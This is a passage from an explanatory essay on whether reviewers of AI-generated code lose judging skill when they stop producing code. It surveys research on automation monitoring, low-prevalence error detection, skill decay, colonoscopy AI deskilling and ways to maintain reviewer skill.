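| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
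| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%, so they account for almost all of the gap between the groups. The people who relied on the AI to fix errors took longest and scored lowest, so time on the task doesn't explain the gap.

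The engineers in the first two rows are the most relevant to whether people have to produce code to learn to judge it. They had the AI write code for them, asked about it, and did at least as well on the quiz as people who had written everything by hand. But there were only five of them, and they chose their own approach, so they may already have been better at understanding unfamiliar code. Shen and Tamkin don't claim that how engineers used the AI caused the differences in their scores.

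The engineers without AI ran into more errors, including errors in using the Trio concepts that the quiz covered, and had to resolve them alone. This may explain why they were better at debugging. If so, they benefited from encountering errors and working out the causes. Writing code is a reliable way to get that practice, but a reviewer could also get it from code with deliberately added bugs.

The experiment didn't include code reviewers. Nobody planted mistakes in the assistant's code or told the AI group to check it for any, so an engineer who accepted all of it unread was doing what the instructions encouraged. The experiment compares people who wrote code alone with people who had as much AI help as they liked, rather than people who wrote code with people who judged it.

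The study also tested what engineers learned in about an hour, rather than what experts retain. The quiz covered concepts the engineers had met minutes before, and Shen and Tamkin say they can't tell whether it predicts skill in the longer term.

### Practice over several years

A much larger study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete at solving difficult problems, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce restrictions on AI, so the researchers looked in users' practice records for a pattern that might indicate they were using AI instead of practising.

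Among users with no known link to the main international student competitions, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly. This association did not appear among users who had qualified for those competitions. Some recent entrants even did better in contests without AI if their own practice had shifted further towards the pattern.

The researchers suggest that qualifying rounds, which forbid AI, let through people who use AI to support their practice and stop people who use it as a substitute. The same record of practice could then come from someone who was learning quickly or barely learning. That fits the Trio experiment, where some of the small groups got similar help from the AI but learned very different amounts. However, the users weren't randomly assigned to anything, and contests measure how well people solve problems, not how well they find bugs in other people's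 solutions.

### What developers report

Developers have worried about losing such skills for some time. In the survey for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 94 respondents were concerned about relying too heavily on AI, 88 about gaps in their knowledge and 87 about becoming poor at solving problems. Some developers described people who "just throw the error" at ChatGPT instead of learning to debug. In interviews, developers also said that having an AI build a new technology into their program, rather than asking it about the technology, could leave them with only a superficial understanding.

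This testimony is better evidence of how the work has changed than of how many bugs people miss. Engineers may not notice that their reviewing has got worse, since the errors they miss are seldom discovered, or they may mistake slower coding for a loss of judgement.

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do. Of their accounts, 45% described doing familiar work faster, but 37% described work that had been beyond their reach. A developer doing this new work is reviewing code of a kind they may never have been able to write, so they have no old skill to lose and have to learn to judge the code as they review it. Some developers described writing down their unstated standards so that AI could follow them. Those notes might also help the next reviewer, if the people who write them still know what usually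 goes wrong.

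## Watching and controlling: who notices when an automatic system fails

Someone watching an autopilot has to notice a fault while the aircraft keeps moving, whereas a code reviewer can stop and reread a line. Since the 1960s, psychologists and engineers have studied how well people notice such faults, often by comparing people who control a system by hand with people who monitor an automatic controller doing the same job.

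People who only watch an automatic system can be worse at noticing its failures for two reasons. They may be less engaged at that moment, because their attention has drifted or they can't feel how the system responds. They may also have less skill, because they have never controlled such a system or gave it up years ago. Only a lack of skill would show that judging depends on practice at producing. Most experiments compare someone who is controlling with someone who is watching, so either reason could explain their results.

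### Training by controlling and training by watching

Kessel and Wickens (1982) avoided this problem in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* by giving the same monitoring task to people who had trained in different ways. Their earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, describes the set-up in detail.

Eighteen male students, in three groups, saw a target wander across a screen while a cursor tried to follow it and random disturbances pushed the cursor off course. Some students steered the cursor with a stick. For others, a simulated autopilot did the steering and they only watched. The cursor's speed $v$ depended on the stick's position $u$ roughly like this:

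$$v(t) = (1-a)\,u(t) + a\int_0^t u(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Normally $a$ was 0.3, so the cursor responded fairly directly to the stick. In a "failure", $a$ jumped to 0.9. The speed then depended mostly on how far and how long the stick had stayed to one side, which made the cursor much harder to stop.

Students pressed a trigger when they noticed a failure. Each 150-second trial contained about five failures, which the computer introduced only when the cursor was close to the target, so that a sudden jump would not reveal them. Students could earn more by detecting failures well, and they learned how they had done after each trial. Kessel and Wickens scored them with the formula $10A - L$, where $L$ is the average delay in seconds and $A$ is a measure of accuracy (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) that, like d', takes false alarms into account.

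Each group worked one way for three days, then either switched or carried on for three more:

| Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 | Detection on days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Monitored | Better than that of people monitoring for the first time |
| Monitored | Controlled | Better at first than that of people controlling for the first time, but no different by the next day |
| Monitored | Monitored | No better than on days 1–3 |

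The former controllers' advantage can't come from engagement, because everyone in that comparison was only watching. Extra time in the laboratory probably doesn't explain it either, since the students who monitored for all six days had the same extra time and gained nothing from it.

Engagement mattered too. By the last three days, both groups had trained in both ways, but the students who were controlling still detected failures better than the former controllers who were now monitoring.

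This experiment is some of the best evidence that doing a task can teach people something about judging it that they don't learn from practice at judging alone. Both kinds of trainee practised spotting failures for the same number of days and got feedback. But with six students in a group, the benefit of having controlled the system was barely statistically significant. The former controllers had also stopped only days earlier, so the experiment can't show whether people lose the skill over years of monitoring, as Bainbridge (1983) feared.

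### What controlling may teach

Researchers usually explain such results with an internal model, a person's mental representation of how a system behaves. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) describes the observer as constantly comparing this model with the real system and reporting a failure when the two differ too much. An observer with a more accurate model should therefore notice smaller faults.

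Kessel and Wickens suggest several reasons why controllers might have better models. Controllers feel the position and effort of their hands as well as seeing the screen. They can also test a suspicion by moving the stick and watching what happens, while someone who is only monitoring has to wait for the autopilot to do something informative.

In 1985, a China Airlines jumbo jet lost power in one engine over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept correcting the resulting pull to one side. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. American investigators concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. A pilot flying by hand, rather than monitoring the autopilot, might have noticed that the plane needed more and more correction.

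But the sense of touch may matter less than this explanation implies. Gawron's *Is Something Wrong?* (2019) describes a follow-up in which Kessel and Wickens removed the stick's resistance, expecting failures to become harder to detect. Detection didn't get worse, though people could presumably still feel where their hands were.

In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, Ephrath and Young (1981) had people steer as usual until two seconds before the system changed, then switched the screen to a recording that their movements did not affect. When the same people stayed in control, they noticed the change within a second in about 70% of runs. With the recording, they needed three to five seconds to reach 70%, as they did when they only watched. Their hands were busy in both steering conditions, so the delay came from losing the system's response to their actions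 rather than from idleness.

None of this fully explains why the former controllers were better monitors, because they no longer had a stick to feel or to test the system with. They must have brought something with them from their training. Kessel and Wickens found that the former controllers relied on different visual cues from people who had only monitored, so controlling may have taught them where to look. Perhaps the other monitors could have been told about those cues, just as novices learned what to look for from the chick sexers' instruction sheet. The experiment didn't test this, nor did it include people who could nudge the system occasionally without steering it. If a few nudges taught people as much as steering did, the benefit would come from experimenting, which reviewers can often do too.

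Training people both to control and to monitor may not combine the advantages of each. In an earlier study by Wickens and Kessel, the same people controlled in some trials and monitored in others, and the advantage of controlling was about a fifth as large as in the later experiment. Monitors did as well as they did later, but controllers did worse. Kessel and Wickens suspect that people who also monitored learned to rely on what they saw even when what they felt through their hands was more informative.

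### When controlling gets in the way

In a more realistic task, pilots were better at detecting failures when they watched the autopilot than when they flew. In *Detection by Pilots of System Failures during Instrument Landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977), 15 professional pilots landed a simulated airliner without being able to see the runway. They flew it entirely by hand, left it entirely to the autopilot, or let the autopilot control either the sideways or the up-and-down movement while they controlled the other. The failures slowly steered the aircraft off course. Pilots noticed them sooner in a direction that the autopilot was controlling, and missed them only in a direction they were controlling themselves.

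Ephrath and Curry found that pilots' workload was lowest when they only monitored and highest when they flew by hand. A pilot who is busy keeping the aircraft steady has less attention left for checking whether it is on course. The kind of failure probably mattered too. In Kessel and Wickens' experiment, the system responded differently to the stick after a failure, so a controller could feel the change. In the landings, the guidance was wrong but the aircraft handled as before. One of the faults took 100 seconds to push the aircraft 1.25 degrees off course.

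William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Gawron considers this a plausible way to reconcile the two sets of results. It also fits experiments in which people detected failures while doing another task. Mental arithmetic made people who were monitoring worse at detecting failures, but an extra steering task didn't. For people who were controlling, the extra steering task did more harm than the arithmetic. Monitoring evidently takes a different kind of mental effort from controlling.

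A programmer absorbed in making a function work may similarly overlook that it solves the wrong problem, while a colleague who only reads it notices at once. These experiments didn't involve writing code, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that producing work could improve a person's skill at judging it and still hinder their judgment while they are producing it.

### The same people in control and out of it

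When the same people both watch and control a system, any difference between their results in the two jobs is more likely to come from engagement than from skill. Researchers ran several experiments of this kind with air traffic controllers after planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes, which would leave controllers mostly watching.

*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* summarizes an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) in which certified controllers handled simulated traffic both actively and passively. When active, the controllers gave instructions to keep aircraft apart. When passive, they only clicked a button when they noticed that two aircraft were on course to come too close. They detected these conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when active and 197 seconds ahead when passive. The delay occurred only in heavy traffic, where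 passive controllers detected conflicts almost two minutes later than active ones.

Passive monitoring made the controllers slower, but it did not significantly change how many conflicts they missed. The amount of traffic mattered far more to that number. They missed 65% of conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic.

Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, measured situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They timed controllers' answers to questions about the traffic during simulations. The controllers answered more slowly when monitoring than when actively controlling traffic, especially when traffic was heavy, but believed they were equally aware in both roles. They also found monitoring less work. A supervisor may therefore feel relaxed and well informed without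 being engaged or knowing what is happening.

Low awareness can also slow people down once they know the automation has failed. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. After it failed, those with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris list loss of skill among the general causes of such problems, but they attribute the low awareness in their experiment mainly to processing information passively.

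Using an automatic system actively may also help people after the system is gone. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults on a simulated ship. Some had to enter readings from the affected equipment before a program advised them, while for others the program did the whole diagnosis. The advice was the same, but students with the fully automatic version took more wrong actions. When the researchers took both programs away, the students who had entered readings solved problems in a more structured way. They had done only part of the diagnosis themselves, so people may get some of the benefit of producing work without producing all of it. This result doesn't show whether they noticed more faults.

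### Long watches and rare failures

Even a skilled and conscientious person finds it hard to watch for something that seldom happens. Attention tends to decline over a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to Gawron, people in laboratory watch tasks do better when signals are frequent, strong and long-lasting, and also after taking stimulants or under threat of an electric shock. None of these changes gives people more knowledge of what they are watching, so missing many signals late in a watch is poor evidence of low skill.

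Some failures are also harder to notice than others. In a 1968 study that Gawron reviews, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft the wrong way. It is easy to miss an action that doesn't happen, much as receptive bilinguals tended to overlook missing word endings.

Rarity makes people miss things even when they can look for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by having people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

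Part of the reason is that people adjust their cutoff. If a share $p$ of items is flawed, an observer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should flag an item when

$$\frac{P(\text{impression}\mid\text{flawed})}{P(\text{impression}\mid\text{sound})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

The ratio $(1-p)/p$ rises from 1 when half of the items are flawed to 99 when one in a hundred is, so the observer should then demand much stronger evidence before reporting a flaw, unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). In some laboratory tasks, they may press "no" too quickly out of habit. Participants caught many of these mistakes when researchers let them correct their last answer.

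Experts also miss things that rarely appear. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, which raised the share of all scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one session, knowing they were in a study, and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

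These radiologists had between five and 30 years' experience and were reading scans every day, so lack of practice can't explain what they missed. Their false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, which gives a d' of about 1.4 and 1.8. With only 50 cases of each kind, that difference could be due to chance. The settings also differed in ways other than how common cancer was, though Evans and colleagues doubt that the radiologists tried harder for a study than for what appeared to be real patients.

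People can miss very rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of searches from a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so this result may partly reflect lack of skill.

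General tiredness or boredom doesn't fully explain the effect of rarity. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched for a common target and a rare one at the same time, so a drop in alertness should have affected both. But they were slower to notice the rare one and missed it more often.

As automatic systems improve, the people checking them will probably miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even if their skill stays the same. Gawron describes experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people noticed fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. But the total number of missed errors can still fall. At Wolfe's miss rates, searchers would miss 3.5 targets per 100 pictures when half the pictures contained one, and 0.3 when one in a hundred did.

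Attempts to stop people missing rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was adding short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. It also produced more false alarms. Planting extra errors in the work that reviewers check might have a similar effect. If so, reviewers would catch a larger share of errors partly because they had become more willing to object.

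### How to separate engagement from skill

Researchers could test skill alone by asking people who produce the work and people who only review it to judge the same new cases, so that both groups see the same share of flawed items. Both groups would be rested and have the same time limit.

Testing engagement requires comparing the same people's results in different conditions. Researchers could plant a few errors across several weeks of ordinary reviews, then give the same reviewers a short session of similar cases in which errors were common. If engineers who had stopped writing code missed many errors in their daily work but did as well in the short session as colleagues who still wrote code, shorter shifts or smaller queues would probably help them more than going back to writing code. If they did worse than those colleagues in the short session too, they would appear to lack skill.

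## Keeping the skill to judge after production stops

In the early 1980s, many of the people who monitored automated factories had once run the same processes by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that these factories depended on skills that the operators were losing and that their successors might never acquire.

An experienced operator controlling a process by hand changes a setting with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades without use, so a former expert who takes over in an emergency may make the process swing back and forth. The operator then can't easily tell whether strange readings come from a fault or from clumsy control. Losing the skill to produce can therefore make judging harder, at least for someone who judges by intervening. A programmer who tests a suspicion by editing the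 code could have the same trouble if the edit contains a mistake.

Bainbridge also argued that people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on what they know and seeing the results. She didn't measure how fast either kind of skill fades. An employer would need to know this, since a skill that fades over thirty years calls for a different response from one that fades in six months.

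### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. After people stopped using a skill, they lost half of their training gains in about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy and about 13 months on tests of speed. The faster loss of accuracy may be a problem for reviewers, whose work depends on it.

But these figures measure only how well people can still produce. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, included only tests in which people had to perform a physical task. It excluded multiple-choice tests, in which people recognise the right answer. The studies also compared performance at the end of training with performance later, so they are weak evidence about someone who has practised for twenty years. Of the 493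 gaps between training and later testing in Tatel's main analysis, only 14 were longer than a year. The length of the gap explained about 14% of the variation in how much accuracy people lost, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular skill.

An older review, by Winfred Arthur and colleagues in 1998, included mental tasks such as searching for a target among other items. It found that mental skills faded faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. If that holds for experts, a veteran who stops producing may lose more than the mechanical part of the job. However, half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and some of the losses look implausibly large. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of about one standard deviation after one to seven days, while Tatel, who repeated the analysis with studies of physical skills from the same period, found a loss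 in accuracy of only 0.13 after a week or less. Mental skills may fade that much faster, or the older estimate may be too high. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which focused on work-relevant skills, found a moderate loss overall but no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In an experiment published in 1906, a researcher named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. He and others who tested themselves this way usually started below their old level but returned to it in less time than they had first taken to reach it. A rusty reviewer might therefore need only a short refresher.

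### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have for decades handed over routine flying to automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator and found that those who relied on automation had kept their skill at controlling the aircraft better than their skill at the thinking that manual flight requires. This includes tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument has failed.

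Recognising a failed instrument is a kind of judging, so the result counts against the idea that programmers who stop writing code will lose only speed. These pilots' manual flying skills seem to have held up better than their thinking skills. But Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the same pilots did these tasks before they relied on automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the thinking tasks, so how people supervise may matter as well as how often they fly by hand.

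In a study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. This is good evidence that extensive past experience doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice, though the pilots weren't randomly assigned to fly more or less. However, the study didn't test whether the pilots could spot faults in someone else's approach.

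### What people still recognise after decades

Harry Bahrick's 1984 study of Spanish learned at school gives a reason to expect the skill to judge work to last longer than the skill to produce it. He tested more than 700 people, some of whom had taken their last Spanish class 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used the language since. Their knowledge declined for the first few years and then stayed fairly level for decades. People did better when they had to recognise the right word than when they had to recall it.

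Some of that advantage comes from guessing, since anyone can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. But recognising a word also demands less of memory than retrieving it. A reviewer's task is usually closer to recognition, because the finished work is already on the screen.

The findings on pilots and Spanish students may be compatible, because working out an aircraft's position takes several steps of reasoning, while recognising a word takes almost none. Reviewers who stop producing may go on recognising familiar mistakes for many years but get worse at working out whether an unfamiliar piece of work is sound. Bainbridge similarly wrote that training operators to recognise known faults doesn't prepare them for unknown ones.

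### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens unaided judgement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors had begun working with it. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a plausible range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

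The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Other changes are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that some differences between the patients remained after adjustment. She also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of their looking.

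The examinations with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, even though AI usually raises detection in trials. Either the doctors had become so much worse that AI couldn't make up the difference, or something else had changed, such as the share of patients who had adenomas.

The study included only 19 doctors, and much of the drop came from the five women, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Part of the women's drop may be regression to the mean, because their rate started unusually high.

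The secondary outcomes were less worrying. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Perhaps they were mainly missing small growths. But advanced adenomas and cancers are so rare that a decline could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

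Even if the drop is real, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. These doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of the examinations in the second period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. That would be a loss of engagement rather than skill, and a doctor might reverse it within days.

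In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead have shifted their attention from scanning each image to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They recommend regular work with the AI turned off so that doctors can still work without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

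### What happened when the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial followed the same doctors before, during and after a period with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, six of whom had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

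| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds at the start, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that range, the chance of finding a polyp would fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish estimate, 0.69, is just outside the range, but it is also uncertain.

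Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, their trial could have missed it, because it averages each doctor's examinations over a long final phase. A doctor who did worse in the first twenty examinations and then recovered would have an almost unchanged average. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in this phase, one of them only 14.

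A Japanese study supports the same conclusion as the Norwegian one. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years in a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, though, which could hide some harm from AI. A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. Its authors suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would make aided work worse without showing that anyone had lost skill.

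Much larger studies exist, but they have measured how well doctors do when AI is available. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes one with more than 334,000 American colonoscopies, in which detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals that received AI. The study's first author, Jason Dominitz, still considers it an open question whether experienced doctors get worse at finding growths on their own.

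All of these doctors went on examining patients. They handled the camera, looked at the bowel and decided what to remove, with or without a machine pointing things out. None of them switched to only reviewing, so the studies are about people who do a job with help. An engineer who no longer writes any code has given up much more than these doctors did.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

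Organisations also decide how much practice their staff get. Gan and Gan model an organisation that looks for errors with the help of an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. In the model, skill fades unless the organisation spends money on training or reserves routine work for practice. It weighs that cost against the harm from missed errors.

In the model, evidence from different sources adds up in units of d' squared, where d' measures how well a reviewer tells flawed from sound work:

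$$d'^2 = 0.25 + K + C$$

The 0.25 is what people could do without special training, $K$ is the skill that training and practice add, and $C$ is what the checker adds while it works. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, a higher $d'$ means a higher catch rate.

Each extra unit of evidence helps less when there is already a lot of it. When people have little skill, say $K = 0.48$, one more unit of human skill raises the catch rate by about 10 percentage points if the checker is weak ($C = 2.25$), but by only about 0.2 points if it is strong ($C = 16$). An organisation with the strong checker therefore has little reason to pay for more human skill, except as insurance against a failure.

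Gan and Gan calculate how much skill organisations would keep with three different checkers, and what would happen if the checker failed after working for a long time:

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
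| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with invented settings, and no organisation has measured anything like them. They also depend on the assumptions that skill fades and that work done with the checker's help maintains it only if the organisation sets that work aside as practice. If ordinary reviewing maintained people's skill, the fall to 21.5% would be smaller or might not happen.

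The organisation in the last row has made a defensible choice. It performs badly in an emergency but very well most of the time, so averaged over good and bad periods it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. An organisation that can't accept poor performance in an emergency could set a minimum catch rate. Requiring staff to catch at least half of the errors during any failure would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. An organisation could also tell reviewers to be stricter while the checker is down. Accepting false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5% would raise the catch rate at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no extra skill.

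Retraining people after the checker fails takes time. Suppose the work requires a skill of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps in the fourth period after the failure begins. The staff must get through the failure's first period and three more on the skill they already have. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left at the end, they need to start with

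$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

or 37% more than the work requires. The reserve could be smaller if checking by hand during the failure maintained their skill, or if the organisation already had trainees about to qualify. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows the yearly loss for a code reviewer or an auditor, and everything depends on it.

### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require practice. In the United States, a licensed operator of a nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. To fly, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

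Such rules can be hard to check. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skills. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

Hours are also an indirect measure. An operator could work all seven shifts without anything going wrong and gain little practice at noticing faults. The yearly test would suit an employer of reviewers better because it can reveal a decline in skill whatever the cause. A software company could copy both requirements by asking reviewers to write a set amount of code each quarter and testing them once a year, without AI, on programs with known bugs. The test would be the more useful requirement until someone shows that writing code helps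 reviewers keep their skill.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that suggestion seemed laughable. A very simple simulator can teach the basics of how a process behaves, she wrote, but only a realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions. Most reviewers don't need fast reactions, so a folder of old programs with known faults might replace the simulator at very little cost.

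### An experiment on retention

None of these studies has taken experts who could already judge well, stopped some of them producing, and measured their unaided detection over several years. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and periodically testing people without it. That would show how the tool affects skill, but not necessarily how producing less affects it, because the teams might also change how much they review and how much feedback they get.

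An experiment could separate these by randomly assigning experienced engineers to different kinds of work:

| Group | Work during the study | Told about errors they missed? |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | Reviewing all week | Only when somebody happens to notice |
| Review with feedback | Reviewing all week | Yes, soon after each review |
| Review with some production | Reviewing four days, writing code by hand on the fifth | Only when somebody happens to notice |

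All three groups would work the same hours, and their reviews would contain the same seeded errors at the same rate. They would take a test without AI at the start and then every six months for at least two years, with new cases each time. The cases should include subtle and unfamiliar errors, since people may stop noticing those first. A small fourth group would do neither job, for comparison.

If the review-only group got worse and the group that also wrote code didn't, writing code would have helped maintain judgement. If the feedback group kept its skill too, writing code wouldn't be the only way to maintain it, and a company could choose whichever method was cheaper. If nobody got worse, the worry about veterans would look exaggerated, at least over two years.

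The main practical difficulty is the length of the test. Even a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound programs measures one person's sensitivity (d') imprecisely. Comparing groups of 40 people could still reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 in their average change in d', provided that people within a group changed by similar amounts. For a reviewer with a d' of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, losing 0.2 would mean catching about 56% of errors instead of 64%. But reviewing 200 programs at ten minutes each takes 33 hours, and few employers would give up most of a working week for every test. A test with 40 programs would take less than seven hours but would need about 200 people per group to be equally precise.

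Some engineers in the review-only groups would write code at home, so the researchers would have to ask about it. Those who missed writing code most might resign, and the researchers would have to keep testing as many of them as they could after they left.

After the last test, everyone could spend two weeks writing code by hand and then take another test. If the review-only engineers had lost some skill but quickly recovered it, as Swift's experience with the typewriter suggests they might, an occasional refresher would be enough.
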